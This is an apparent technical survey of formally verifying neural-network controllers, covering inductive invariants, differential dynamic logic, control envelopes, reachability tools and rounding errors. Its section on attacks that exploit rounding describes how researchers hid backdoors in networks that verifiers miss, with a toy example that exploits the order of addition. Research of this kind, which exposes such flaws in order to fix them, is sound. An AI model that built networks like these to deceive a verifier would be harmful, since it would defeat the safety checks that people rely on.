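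This theorem is similar to Leroy's, but applies to a verifier instead of a compiler. If the definition is sound, so is the generated code. ConstraintFlow has a separate method for checking the definition. Unlike a certificate, the theorem covers every run of the program. However, it leaves more in the trusted base, including the tensor operations that the code calls and the hardware that runs them. A mistake there could still produce a wrong answer, and no certificate would reveal it.

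Neuton generated eight verification methods, which Singh and colleagues tested on 32 networks. Four were established methods, and the generated code ran at speeds competitive with their hand-optimised versions, where those existed. Two others had existed only as definitions that nobody had run. The last two were new. One of them, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them. Much of the speed comes from a compact way of storing tensors and rules that replace slow sequences of operations. Without these, the generated code was 30 times slower on average and often crashed or ran out of time.

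### Proof-carrying neuro-symbolic code

George Necula introduced the term "proof-carrying code" almost thirty years ago, and it now covers a range of methods that keep a program and its proof together. A program and its proof can stop matching when people write them in different languages. Komendantskaya proposes extending the idea to neuro-symbolic programs, which combine ordinary code with a trained network. Such a program would come with proofs of the network, embedding and system lemmas from the previous section.

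She argues that this requires a language that can pass each proof to a suitable tool. It also requires certificates, so that the results do not depend on trusting the network verifiers. The language should use the same specification to train the network, since a network trained only on examples may not have the property that the proof relies on.

Vehicle now provides much of the first part, and the Imandra checker is a start on the second, but the two are not yet connected. Vehicle exports the network's property to Imandra as an axiom, even though the verified checker also runs there. Connecting them would replace that axiom with a checked result, but only for networks that Marabou can handle and whose certificates are small enough to check. Komendantskaya also expects the problem to return with newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees, because checking their answers will require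 formal libraries for probability theory.

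## How does a property of single decisions yield safety at all times?

Network verifiers check properties of single decisions, but in a closed loop each decision changes the next input. The rule v ≤ p is enough to keep the robot safe because its plant model lets it change to any speed instantly. A machine with momentum can crash even if its controller gives an acceptable output in every state.

Suppose the robot is 12 metres from the wall, moving at 8 metres per second, and can slow down by at most 2 metres per second each second. If it brakes as hard as possible, it moves 6, 4 and 2 metres in the next three seconds and stops exactly at the wall. If it keeps its speed, it ends up 4 metres from the wall after one second, which still satisfies p ≥ 0. But the lowest speed it can choose next is 6 metres per second, which takes it 2 metres past the wall. A controller that avoids the wall for the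 next second whenever it can may therefore still make a later crash unavoidable.

### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant rules this out. It is a condition on the state that meets three requirements:

- it holds in every permitted starting state;
- if it holds before a step of the closed loop, it also holds after that step;
- every state in which it holds is safe.

The first two requirements imply that the condition holds after any number of steps. The third then implies that the states reached are all safe.

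For the original robot with w = 0.9, the condition p ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant. The first requirement holds because the robot starts at a non-negative distance, and the second because the earlier proof by cases showed that a single step from any non-negative distance leads to another. The third holds because p ≥ 0 is the safety requirement itself. The robot therefore never drives into the wall. With w = 1.1, the second requirement fails because a step from p = 1 leads to p = −0.1.

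For the robot with momentum, p ≥ 0 is not inductive under any controller, because no decision can keep it true when the robot is at 4 metres with a speed of 8. The invariant must also require enough room to stop, which is 2 metres at a speed of 4, 6 metres at a speed of 6 and 12 metres at a speed of 8. A controller that keeps a speed of 8 at 12 metres violates this stronger condition immediately, a second before the crash.

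The vancomycin proof by Sirman and colleagues is also an induction of this kind, with one step for each dose.

### Differential dynamic logic

The equation "next distance = p − v" gives the robot's position only once a second. Real machines move continuously, and their controllers may not run exactly on schedule. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for proving statements about systems that combine computation with continuous motion. Its users describe a system as a hybrid program, built from these commands:

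| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any value |
| ?Q | Continue if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
| x′ = e & Q | Let x change at rate e for any length of time while Q remains true |
| a ∪ b | Run either a or b |
| a; b | Run a, then b |
| a* | Run a any number of times, including none |

The formula [a]Q means that Q is true after every possible run of a. Safety claims usually have the form

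pre → [(ctl; env)*] post.

Here pre describes the permitted starting states, ctl the controller, env the motion of the plant, and post the safe states. The formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state, it will be in a safe state after any number of rounds of control and motion.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, use a robot almost identical to this one. It has to choose a new speed at least once every T seconds. Its model can be written as

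ctl: v := *; ?(v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0)

env: t := 0; p′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T

and the safety claim is

T > 0 and p ≥ 0 → [(ctl; env)*] p ≥ 0.

The proof again uses p ≥ 0 as the invariant. After t seconds of motion, the distance is p − vt. Since v is not negative and t is at most T, this distance is at least p − Tv, which the test in ctl requires to be non-negative. The robot therefore stays out of the wall both at decisions and between them.

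KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL, can check such proofs. It can leave T as a symbol, so one proof covers every reaction time, and handle motion whose equations have no closed-form solution.

### Control envelopes

The program ctl allows every speed that passes the test instead of calculating one. This makes it a control envelope, a rule that gives a set of allowed actions for each state, with a proof that the system stays safe whichever of them the controller chooses. The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope, including networks that nobody has trained yet.

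In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use an envelope for cruise control. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, c the speed at which the gap closes, and B the strongest braking. The invariant is

p > 0 and p ≥ c²/2B,

which means that the car still has room to brake. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows the car to coast, with no braking or acceleration, if

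p − Tc > c²/2B,

so that there will still be room to brake T seconds later. A longer condition covers other accelerations.

The experiments use B = 100 and T = 0.1, without units. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the car needs a gap of 3.125 to brake. Coasting until the next decision would leave a gap of only 2.5, so it is outside the envelope, but braking at half strength is still allowed.

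### From the envelope to the network

An envelope becomes a network property in two steps. The first uses ModelPlex, a method that turns an envelope into an arithmetic formula about the values before and after a decision. With a plus sign for the values afterwards, the robot's formula is

p⁺ = p and v⁺ ≥ 0 and p − T·v⁺ ≥ 0.

The first part means making a decision does not itself move the robot. The envelope allows any decision that satisfies the formula. Engineers originally used ModelPlex to monitor running controllers.

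The second step is VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced. It uses the same formula to check a network before anyone runs it. A verifier has to show that for every state x and network f,

if x satisfies the invariant, then x and the action f(x) satisfy the ModelPlex formula.

For the robot with T = 1, this means that if p ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ f(p) ≤ p. Apart from the 100-metre limit, Vehicle's method required the same property of the robot's controller.

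Teuber and colleagues prove that a network with this property keeps the system safe for unlimited time. The proof is by induction on the number of decisions. Suppose the system has reached a state that is also reachable under the envelope. The invariant holds there, so the network's next action satisfies the formula, which means the envelope allows it. The plant has the same dynamics in both systems, so the next state is also reachable under the envelope. The dL proof already shows that all such states are safe.

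This argument has the same structure as arguments that use Leroy's preservation theorem. Every behaviour of the system with the network is also a behaviour of the system with the envelope, so the network system is safe because the envelope system is.

The query must cover only states that satisfy the invariant. At a gap of 1 and a closing speed of 25, even full braking ends in a crash, so no network could pass a check that included that state.

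Engineers can also restrict the query to the range of values on which they trained the network. Formally, this adds to the plant a test that discards any run leaving the range. The cruise-control query covers gaps of up to 100, so its guarantee has no time limit but ends if the gap exceeds 100.

### Checking formulas with squares

Most network verifiers cannot handle this query because of the square in c²/2B. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a method called Mosaic and a tool, N³V, that applies it to ReLU networks.

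Mosaic encloses each curved constraint between straight lines and splits the query into linear queries for an existing verifier. Any counterexample lies in a region where each ReLU unit stays on or stays off, so the network is linear there. Mosaic substitutes that linear function into the original curved constraint and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. This removes false alarms caused by the straight lines. The solver's problem has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, so it is much smaller than a description of the whole network.

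The way Mosaic divides the query also reduces the amount of checking. For one aircraft network, simply expanding the formula could produce 39 trillion combinations of constraints, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries.

### Unsafe networks that performed well

In the cruise-control study, a network with four layers of 64 units took unsafe actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs. One simulated crash followed a bad decision near the state in the example above, with a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. N³V then proved that the network stayed within the envelope except at gaps below 0.08 with low relative speeds. An induction must cover every reachable state, so the car still needs a backup controller that brakes in that region.

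Another network steered a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of its input space. The simulator drew gusts at random, and the sequences that exposed the fault were extremely rare.

The aircraft study used vertical collision avoidance networks, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units, and the previous advice determines which network runs. A near-collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope for this problem, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it. They considered intruders in level flight.

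Of the eight networks, the two that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one case, a network that had told the pilot to climb then ordered a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. Each analysis took between about 17 minutes and five and a half hours.

The result for the two safe networks is limited. The analysis ignored "clear of conflict" advice, so it does not show whether a network withdraws a warning too soon. A safe network can also advise a climb, and one of the unsafe networks then makes the next decision. A partial search also found counterexamples for both safe networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

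Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to motorway driving, where the other car's speed and the reaction time may vary. They proved an envelope, then found that the networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15.

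A newly trained network's actions matched the specification, but the network was unsafe, with 538 recorded crashes in the simulator's default setting. Braking would have prevented the one crash that is illustrated.

### Following the loop for a limited time

Reachability analysis can prove safety up to a time limit without an envelope or an invariant. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set containing every action the network could take in them, and then calculates a set containing every state the plant could reach before the next decision. It repeats these steps until the time limit. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that long.

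These sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with each step. Suppose the robot with w = 0.9 starts between 9 and 10 metres from the wall. Interval arithmetic puts its speed between 8.1 and 9, and its distance after one step between 9 − 9 = 0 and 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The true range is 0.9 to 1. After a second step, the calculated range is −1.71 to 1.9, which includes positions beyond the wall. The calculated range nearly doubles in width at each step, while the true range shrinks to a tenth of its width.

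As in the single-step check, the error comes from treating speed and distance as independent. Better tools describe the sets with polynomials that preserve the relation between speed and distance. Curved functions and complicated motion still add some error at each step, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results from an annual friendly competition for these tools. The four entrants in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV and Verisig, two other well-known tools, entered in earlier years. The 12 benchmarks include cars, pendulums, aircraft and a spacecraft.

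Of the 23 instances in its results, CORA verified 14, found violations in 7 and reached no answer in 2. One of the 14, a cart balancing a pole, used starting ranges only 40 per cent as wide as the benchmark specified.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA's result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | Verified | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor height | 5 s | Verified | 33 s |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 6 s | Verified | 412 s |
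| Robot navigation, network trained to be robust | 6 s | Verified | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Unknown | 95 s |

The proofs cover short periods and often small sets of starting states. In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car's starting speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and the proof covers five seconds of a journey that might last hours.

Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with 2022 versions of several reachability tools on their own cruise-control network. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving, starting from 0.009 per cent of the states that N³V covered. The other tools, including CORA, gave no answer. The comparison favours N³V, because its developers chose the problem and already had an invariant for it.

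They also tried to prove safety at all times with NNV by showing that no run leaves the invariant. NNV could not represent the invariant's curved boundary, so they replaced it with straight lines and left out states close to the edge, where the check was most likely to fail. With one choice of settings, the check then passed even for the original, unsafe network.

### Learned certificates

Invariants and envelopes usually come from people who understand the plant, but researchers can instead train a second neural network as part of the proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes such a proof as a proof rule combined with a certificate. The rule lists conditions that would establish the desired property, and the certificate is a function that meets them. Researchers train the certificate on sampled states, then use a solver to check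 the conditions on all states.

For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

V(next state) < V(state).

For the robot with w = 0.9, V(p) = p meets these conditions for every p ≥ 0, with the wall as the target. The robot therefore keeps approaching the wall. Because V cannot rise, a robot that starts within 100 metres of the wall stays within 100 metres.

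A barrier certificate is an invariant written as a function. It is non-negative in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and no step can take it from non-negative to negative. For the robot, B(p) = p works. V has the same formula here, but V shows that the robot never moves away, while B shows that it never enters the wall.

A network verifier can check these conditions if the plant, the controller and the certificate form one large function. Li and colleagues show how to do this with α,β-CROWN. One of their examples checks that

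V(next state) < 0.9·V(state) + 0.000001

for every state in a box. The small constant is necessary because V does not change at the target itself, so a strict decrease is impossible there. It also weakens the result. Repeated steps bring V down to about 0.00001, but the condition does not force it any lower. The condition also says nothing about states outside the box, so a full proof has to show that the system stays inside. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to barrier functions.

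A contraction certificate is a way of measuring distance under which two runs of the same system approach each other at a guaranteed rate. Two robots 2 and 6 metres from the wall move to 0.2 and 0.6 metres, so the distance between them falls from 4 metres to 0.4. Beyond 10 metres, both robots drive at the same speed and the distance between them stays the same, so the system does not contract there.

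Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and such a certificate together for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. Training took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation. They calculated guaranteed bounds during training, so the finished controller came with a certified region.

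Much of the improvement comes from rearranging the contraction condition before calculating its bounds. In a small example, two formulas are always equal, and contraction requires that their value never be positive. Interval arithmetic bounds one formula between −5.75 and 1.5 and the other between −5 and 0. Only the second range proves contraction. It is narrower because its formula repeats variables less often.

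Contraction alone does not prove safety. The guarantee holds only inside the certified region, which a run can leave. Two runs can also approach each other while both head towards an obstacle.

### When the proof fails

A failed reachability proof can show that a system is unsafe by producing a complete run from a permitted start to an unsafe state. CORA looks for such runs by random simulation, then confirms them with its set calculations because ordinary simulation is only approximate. It rejected five of the aircraft instances this way, each in less than a tenth of a second. If simulation finds nothing and the calculated sets become too large, the result is "unknown". In the spacecraft benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set grew so quickly that CORA could not decide.

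Given enough time, N³V can list every region where a ReLU network leaves the envelope. Each region contains a real violation, but a violation does not always lead to a collision, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary or the system may never reach the state where the violation occurs. Teuber and colleagues therefore ran simulations from some of these regions to find collisions.

When α,β-CROWN checks a learned certificate, it can return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A controller can be safe even if its certificate is falsified. For the robot with w = 0.9, a verifier would reject p ≥ 1 as an invariant because a robot at 5 metres moves to 0.5, but the invariant p ≥ 0 proves that the robot is safe. Training can continue with the counterexample as a new example, but it may never produce a certificate that works.

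## Does a proof over real numbers survive rounding?

The closed-loop safety proofs made with KeYmaera X and N³V treat a network as a function on real numbers, with every sum and product exact. The processor that runs the controller stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds most results. Leroy's preservation theorem carries a property to the machine code only if somebody proved that property for the semantics that the compiler preserves. For floating-point programs, CompCert preserves the rounded semantics, so the theorem doesn't extend these real-number proofs to the machine code. Becker, Rabe and colleagues note in *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* (2022) that CompCert strictly follows IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

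Let R(x) be the network's exact output and F(x) the output of the rounded program. A network verifier proves that R(x) meets the specification, and a verified compiler guarantees that the machine code computes F(x). Two further facts would connect the proofs:

- |F(x) − R(x)| ≤ δ for every permitted input x;
- every output within δ of R(x) meets the specification.

A proof over real numbers survives rounding if an analysis bounds the rounding error and the proof leaves a safety margin larger than that bound. Alternatively, one can verify the rounded program directly. Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either approach, but most network verification so far has used neither.

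### Why the proofs use real numbers

Verification is much easier over the real numbers. There, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and both bounding lines and Farkas certificates depend on this. Rounding turns each linear piece into a huge number of tiny steps. The plant's equations also use real numbers, and a proof over the reals doesn't have to be repeated for each processor.

*TorchLean* defines a network once, as a graph of operations, and can interpret that graph over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. Users can then state which interpretation a theorem is about. The proofs do not cover the fast routines for graphics processors.

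Rounding can break even the simple robot's proof. Floating-point errors are usually proportional to the number being rounded, so calculating 0.9p directly causes little error near the wall, where 0.9p is tiny. But the embedding x = (p − 50)/50 first subtracts 50, which turns a small distance into a number near −50, where neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are 0.03125 apart. The following calculation is for a robot 2 centimetres from the wall, with every step rounded to 16 bits.

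| Quantity | Exact value | 16-bit value |
|---|---|---|
| p − 50 | −49.98 | −49.96875 |
| x | −0.9996 | −0.99951 |
| 50x + 50 | 0.02 | 0.03125 |
| Speed v | 0.018 | 0.0281 |
| Next distance | 0.002 | −0.0081 |

The robot ends up 8 millimetres past the wall, even though the proof for the exact network is valid. With 32-bit numbers, the same steps cause errors of only a few millionths of a metre. Errors that small would not matter for a real robot, but they still make "p ≥ 0 at all times" false.

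Low precision can also make a controller fail completely. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) describes a controller that accumulated so much rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic that its performance score became "not a number", the floating-point code for an undefined result. Switching between 16 and 32 bits during operation avoided this and took 26.5 per cent less computing time than using 32 bits throughout.

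### The order of addition

Over the real numbers, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but the two can differ in floating-point arithmetic because the program rounds after each addition. Szász (2025) illustrates the problem with sums whose exact value is 2⁵³ + 2. Between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴, 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even integers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives a number halfway between two of them, and the usual rounding rule returns it to 2⁵³.

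| Order | 64-bit result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | 2⁵³ + 2 to 2⁵³ + 2 |

The mathematical definition of a network does not specify the order of additions. A unit with 64 inputs adds 64 products and a bias, and how they are grouped depends on the software library. *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD about work by Konrad Rieck's team there, reports that Intel, Nvidia and Apple libraries for the same job give slightly different results. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads, and if it combines their results as they finish, the order of addition can change between two runs on the same input.

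Compilers can change the result too. With "fast-math" settings, GCC and LLVM regroup sums and products for speed. They may also replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

This is a problem even for verifiers that handle their own rounding carefully. Interval arithmetic can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. In the second row of the table, the bounds contain the exact value but exclude the result a computer gets by adding in the first order. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain whatever output the deployed network produces. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically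 sound without being practically sound.

One solution is a bound that covers every order. However a program groups a sum of n numbers, its error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For 64-bit numbers u is 2⁻⁵³, so the bound for Szász's sum is about 2, which is exactly the error in the first row. But the bound grows with the size of the numbers, even when they cancel and leave a small result.

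### Attacks that exploit rounding

As *TorchLean* recounts, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can be used to refute robustness claims. For already trained networks, they searched for inputs that contradicted the claims of a complete verifier, one that would always give the right answer in exact arithmetic. They also constructed networks for which a verifier based on bounds gave wrong results.

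In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues hid a backdoor, a deliberate fault that a particular input pattern triggers, in a neural network. Rounding errors caused the verifier to miss the backdoor and report a robustness that the network did not have. Adding very small random changes to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected others to be possible.

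Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the environment in which they run. A crude version for the robot could add this term to the speed:

5 · (2⁵³ + 2 − S), where S is the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1.

In exact arithmetic the term is 0, so the robot still satisfies v ≤ p. The term is also 0 on a computer that adds the two ones first, but on a computer that starts with 2⁵³, S comes out 2 too low and the robot drives 10 metres per second faster. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and adds the ones first would find no fault. Szász and colleagues used differences in order and precision to build backdoors of this kind, and concluded that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of lacks practical soundness.

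Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often such failures occur with a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier computes a bound L on how quickly the gap between a classifier's top score and any other score can shrink as the input changes. It certifies an image as robust to changes of size ε if the gap is greater than L·ε. It uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors itself, but its proof assumes that the network makes none either.

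Murray easily found false certificates for three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, and stopped after finding 30 for each. They involved changes to the image of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far smaller than the 0.141 to 0.3 normally tested for these networks. A search among ordinary images found no false certificates at the normal sizes. The search can miss some, but the result suggests that rounding is a minor problem for networks that nobody has tampered with.

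Murray then modified the digit classifier by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic they leave large errors, because it can only represent numbers near a million in steps of 0.0625. If the robot's program added a million to its speed and subtracted it again, a speed of 0.099 would become 0.125. From 11 centimetres away, the robot would overshoot the wall by 1.5 centimetres.

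The modification reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found that at least 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370, or 7.9 per cent of those issued, for a classifier of colour photographs.

Murray's own certifier requires the gap to exceed L·ε plus a bound on the rounding errors for the original image and every image within ε of it. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and lost little accuracy except on the colour photographs. The theory is proved in Rocq, but people run a separate Python implementation that has no such proof. The certifier also excludes smooth functions such as tanh, so it could not handle the drone's fastest network.

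Murray describes an older verifier, ERAN, as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues claim that no verifier they knew of is. Whether a verifier counts as sound depends partly on which orders of operations and machines the word covers, so a useful guarantee has to specify both.

### A margin for the robot

For a controller, δ can be compared directly with the room left before a crash. If the robot with w = 0.9 and b = 0 drives δ metres per second too fast, this has the same effect as setting b to −δ. Near the wall, its next distance is 0.1p − δ, which is negative whenever p is less than 10δ, so the robot hits the wall from short distances, as it did with b = −0.05. An error of a centimetre per second makes every distance below 10 centimetres unsafe. More precise arithmetic shrinks this unsafe region but does not eliminate it.

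With b = 0.25, the robot aims for a speed of 0.9p − 0.25. A speed error of e makes the next distance 0.1p + 0.25 − e, which is never negative if e is at most 0.25. Beyond 10 metres the aimed speed is 8.75, so the next distance is even larger for the same error. Any speed error up to 0.25 metres per second is therefore harmless, whether it comes from rounding, the motors or both.

This works only if the robot can reverse. At the wall, its target speed is −0.25, and the worst permitted error raises that to 0. Without errors, the robot settles about 28 centimetres from the wall.

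### Errors as moves in a game

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber and colleagues turn this kind of margin into a general method. They describe control as a game between two players called Demon and Angel. Despite the names, Demon tries to keep the system safe and Angel tries to make it crash. Each round has four steps:

1. Angel changes the sensor reading by at most a fixed amount.
2. Demon chooses an action that the control envelope allows for that reading.
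3. Angel changes the action by at most δ, which can represent rounding, an imprecise motor or both.
4. The plant moves, starting from its true state.

The envelope is robust if Demon has a strategy that keeps the system safe for unlimited time, whatever Angel does. Differential game logic, an extension of dL, can express this condition, but Teuber and colleagues also give a simpler one that implies it:

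for every state s in the invariant and every possible reading s′ of it, there is an action a that the envelope allows for s′, such that the envelope allows every action within δ of a for s.

This is a statement in real arithmetic, so a solver can in principle always decide whether it is true. If it is false, the envelope may still be robust, because the counterexample may involve a state that the system never reaches.

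Teuber and colleagues confirmed in KeYmaera X that the robot's original envelope, which requires v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0, is not robust. At p = 0 it allows only v = 0, so any upward error causes a crash. Braking earlier doesn't help, because Angel can push the robot a little closer in every round.

Allowing speeds down to −V solves the problem as long as δ is at most V/2. At the wall, Demon can choose −δ, and Angel can then produce any speed from −2δ to 0. All of these speeds are safe, and the envelope allows them if 2δ ≤ V. If there is a second wall W metres behind the robot, the robot must not hit it while reversing at 2δ for T seconds, so δT must be at most W/2.

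A robust envelope shows only that a suitable action exists. The network must actually choose one, so its condition replaces "there is an action a" with the network's own action f(s′). With a perfect sensor and an envelope that allows reversing, the part of this condition that protects the robot from the wall is

p ≥ 0 and −δ ≤ ε ≤ δ imply p − T·(f(p) + ε) ≥ 0.

The error ε becomes one more unknown for the verifier, and f is still a function on real numbers, so existing verifiers can check the condition. This condition extends VerSAILLE's, and proving it guarantees safety for unlimited time with any implementation whose errors stay within δ.

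Teuber and colleagues demonstrate this with a formula in place of a trained network:

v = M − 100/(p + 10).

With M = 10, the robot stops exactly at the wall, which leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5 and T = 1, the robot has been proved safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the distance reading and the speed. If the robot is at the wall but reads a distance of 0.25, the formula gives a speed of about −0.256. The worst speed error raises this to −0.006, so the robot still backs away, but barely.

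### The cruise-control envelope

The method exposed a weakness in the continuous cruise-control envelope from the 2024 VerSAILLE study. That envelope relies on the car being able to brake at exactly its maximum rate, B.

With B = 100, a closing speed of 25 and a gap of 3.125, the car has exactly enough room. If it brakes at 99 instead, the gap closes while the car is still approaching at 2.5. No other allowed action would do better. The envelope was safe in exact arithmetic, but even a tiny error in the acceleration could make it unsafe.

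No proof based on the old envelope could cover the network from the earlier study once its output had an error, but this does not mean that the network would crash. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved the new version safe and robust, and then verified the network against it for errors of up to 1.0.

### Choosing the number of bits

A finite-precision implementation must then stay within the proved error. Teuber and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. Truncating a number to k bits after the point causes an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ. Adding numbers in the same format is exact unless the result is too large, so regrouping such a sum does not change it.

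A tool called Daisy chooses the formats. It calculates a guaranteed bound on the total rounding error, using either intervals or a refinement that tracks how errors depend on each other. Starting from a small number of bits, it increases the precision of every variable until the bound is small enough. It then tries lower precision for groups of variables and keeps the combination that uses the fewest computing resources while still meeting the bound.

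For the formula with M = 9.5, a 32-bit version had a worst-case error of 0.00000537 and took 68 clock cycles. Because the safety proof allows an error of 0.25, Daisy could use a less precise version with at most 17 bits, which took 30 cycles.

The main experiments used two cruise-control networks with 256 ReLU units each and two aircraft networks with 270 each. The first cruise-control network can choose any acceleration in a range, and the second chooses between full braking, coasting and full acceleration. The aircraft networks are the vertical collision-avoidance networks for "do not climb" (DNC) and "do not descend" (DND), the two that had passed the earlier exact check.

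| Network | Error bound δ | Exact check | Check with errors | Bits, same for all variables | Bits saved by mixing | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 3.66% | 567 |
| Cruise control, three choices | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 2.14% | 579 |
| Aircraft, DNC | 25⁻³ | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 42 | 6.18% | 655 |
| Aircraft, DND | 25⁻³ | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 5.2% | 656 |

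The paper gives the aircraft bound as 25⁻³, which equals 0.000064. This is an unusual way to write an error bound and may be a misprint.

Teuber and colleagues describe the extra verification effort as insignificant. That description fits three of the networks, but the continuous cruise-control check took more than four times as long. Generating the code took between one and a half and just over two hours per network. Mixing formats saved few bits and hardly any time, unlike in the small example. The cycle counts come from a compiler for FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

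When a network chooses from a list and two options have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change the choice. Adding more bits cannot prevent this for every input. The proof therefore has to show that both choices are safe wherever an error of up to δ could switch between them.

The method also depends on tools that can handle large networks. Daisy works best on straight-line code, so Teuber and colleagues added a step that unrolls a network's loops before the analysis and another that restores them afterwards. They considered Aster, a tool for neural networks that Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, but found it was limited to 32 bits and its estimates were too loose for deeper networks.

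### Verifying the rounded network directly

A quantised network uses low-precision integers or fixed-point numbers, and a verifier can avoid the error bound by modelling its bits exactly. The verifier represents each number as a list of bits and each addition or multiplication as a logical formula about those bits, and a solver searches for an input that violates the property. A proof then applies to the actual integer arithmetic, including its rounding and overflow.

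The disadvantage is that rounding the numbers to a finite set seems to make verification harder in the worst case, although there are fewer possible inputs. Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying a quantised network against a specification about bits is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also contains harder problems.

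Bit-level tools also fit poorly with closed-loop proofs. Teuber and colleagues note that these tools cannot handle the real-valued polynomial conditions that VerSAILLE produces, such as the cruise-control rule with c²/2B. The tools also usually check a network's inputs and outputs without modelling the plant. Direct verification therefore better suits a small network with a simple rule, or a case where a general error bound would be too loose to prove anything.

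### Compilation with a proved error bound

In RealCake, an extension of CakeML, Becker and colleagues build the error bound into the compiler's theorem. They argue that engineers usually design numerical programs with real numbers in mind, so the machine code need not reproduce every rounding step of the source. RealCake may regroup operations, as fast-math compilers do, as long as the result stays within an error the user chooses.

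Their example is a controller for a jet-engine compressor, written as a formula in two state variables, x₁ and x₂. An earlier proof had shown that the controller is stable as long as its errors are small enough, and Becker and colleagues chose 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031, as the limit for rounding. For x₁ from 0 to 5 and x₂ from −20 to 5, RealCake automatically proves that

|w − r| ≤ 2⁻⁵,

where w is the number that the machine code prints and r is the exact value of the original formula. The theorem covers the whole program, including the code that reads the inputs and prints the result.

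RealCake gets this result by translation validation. A separate analysis calculates and proves an error bound for each program, and RealCake combines that proof with the proofs of the optimiser and the compiler. If the analysis cannot establish the bound, RealCake produces no theorem for that program. Becker and colleagues applied the method to 51 small programs from a standard collection. Regrouping and related changes made the code only 3 per cent faster on average, while a separate optimisation that moves constants out of repeated calculations gave a much larger gain.

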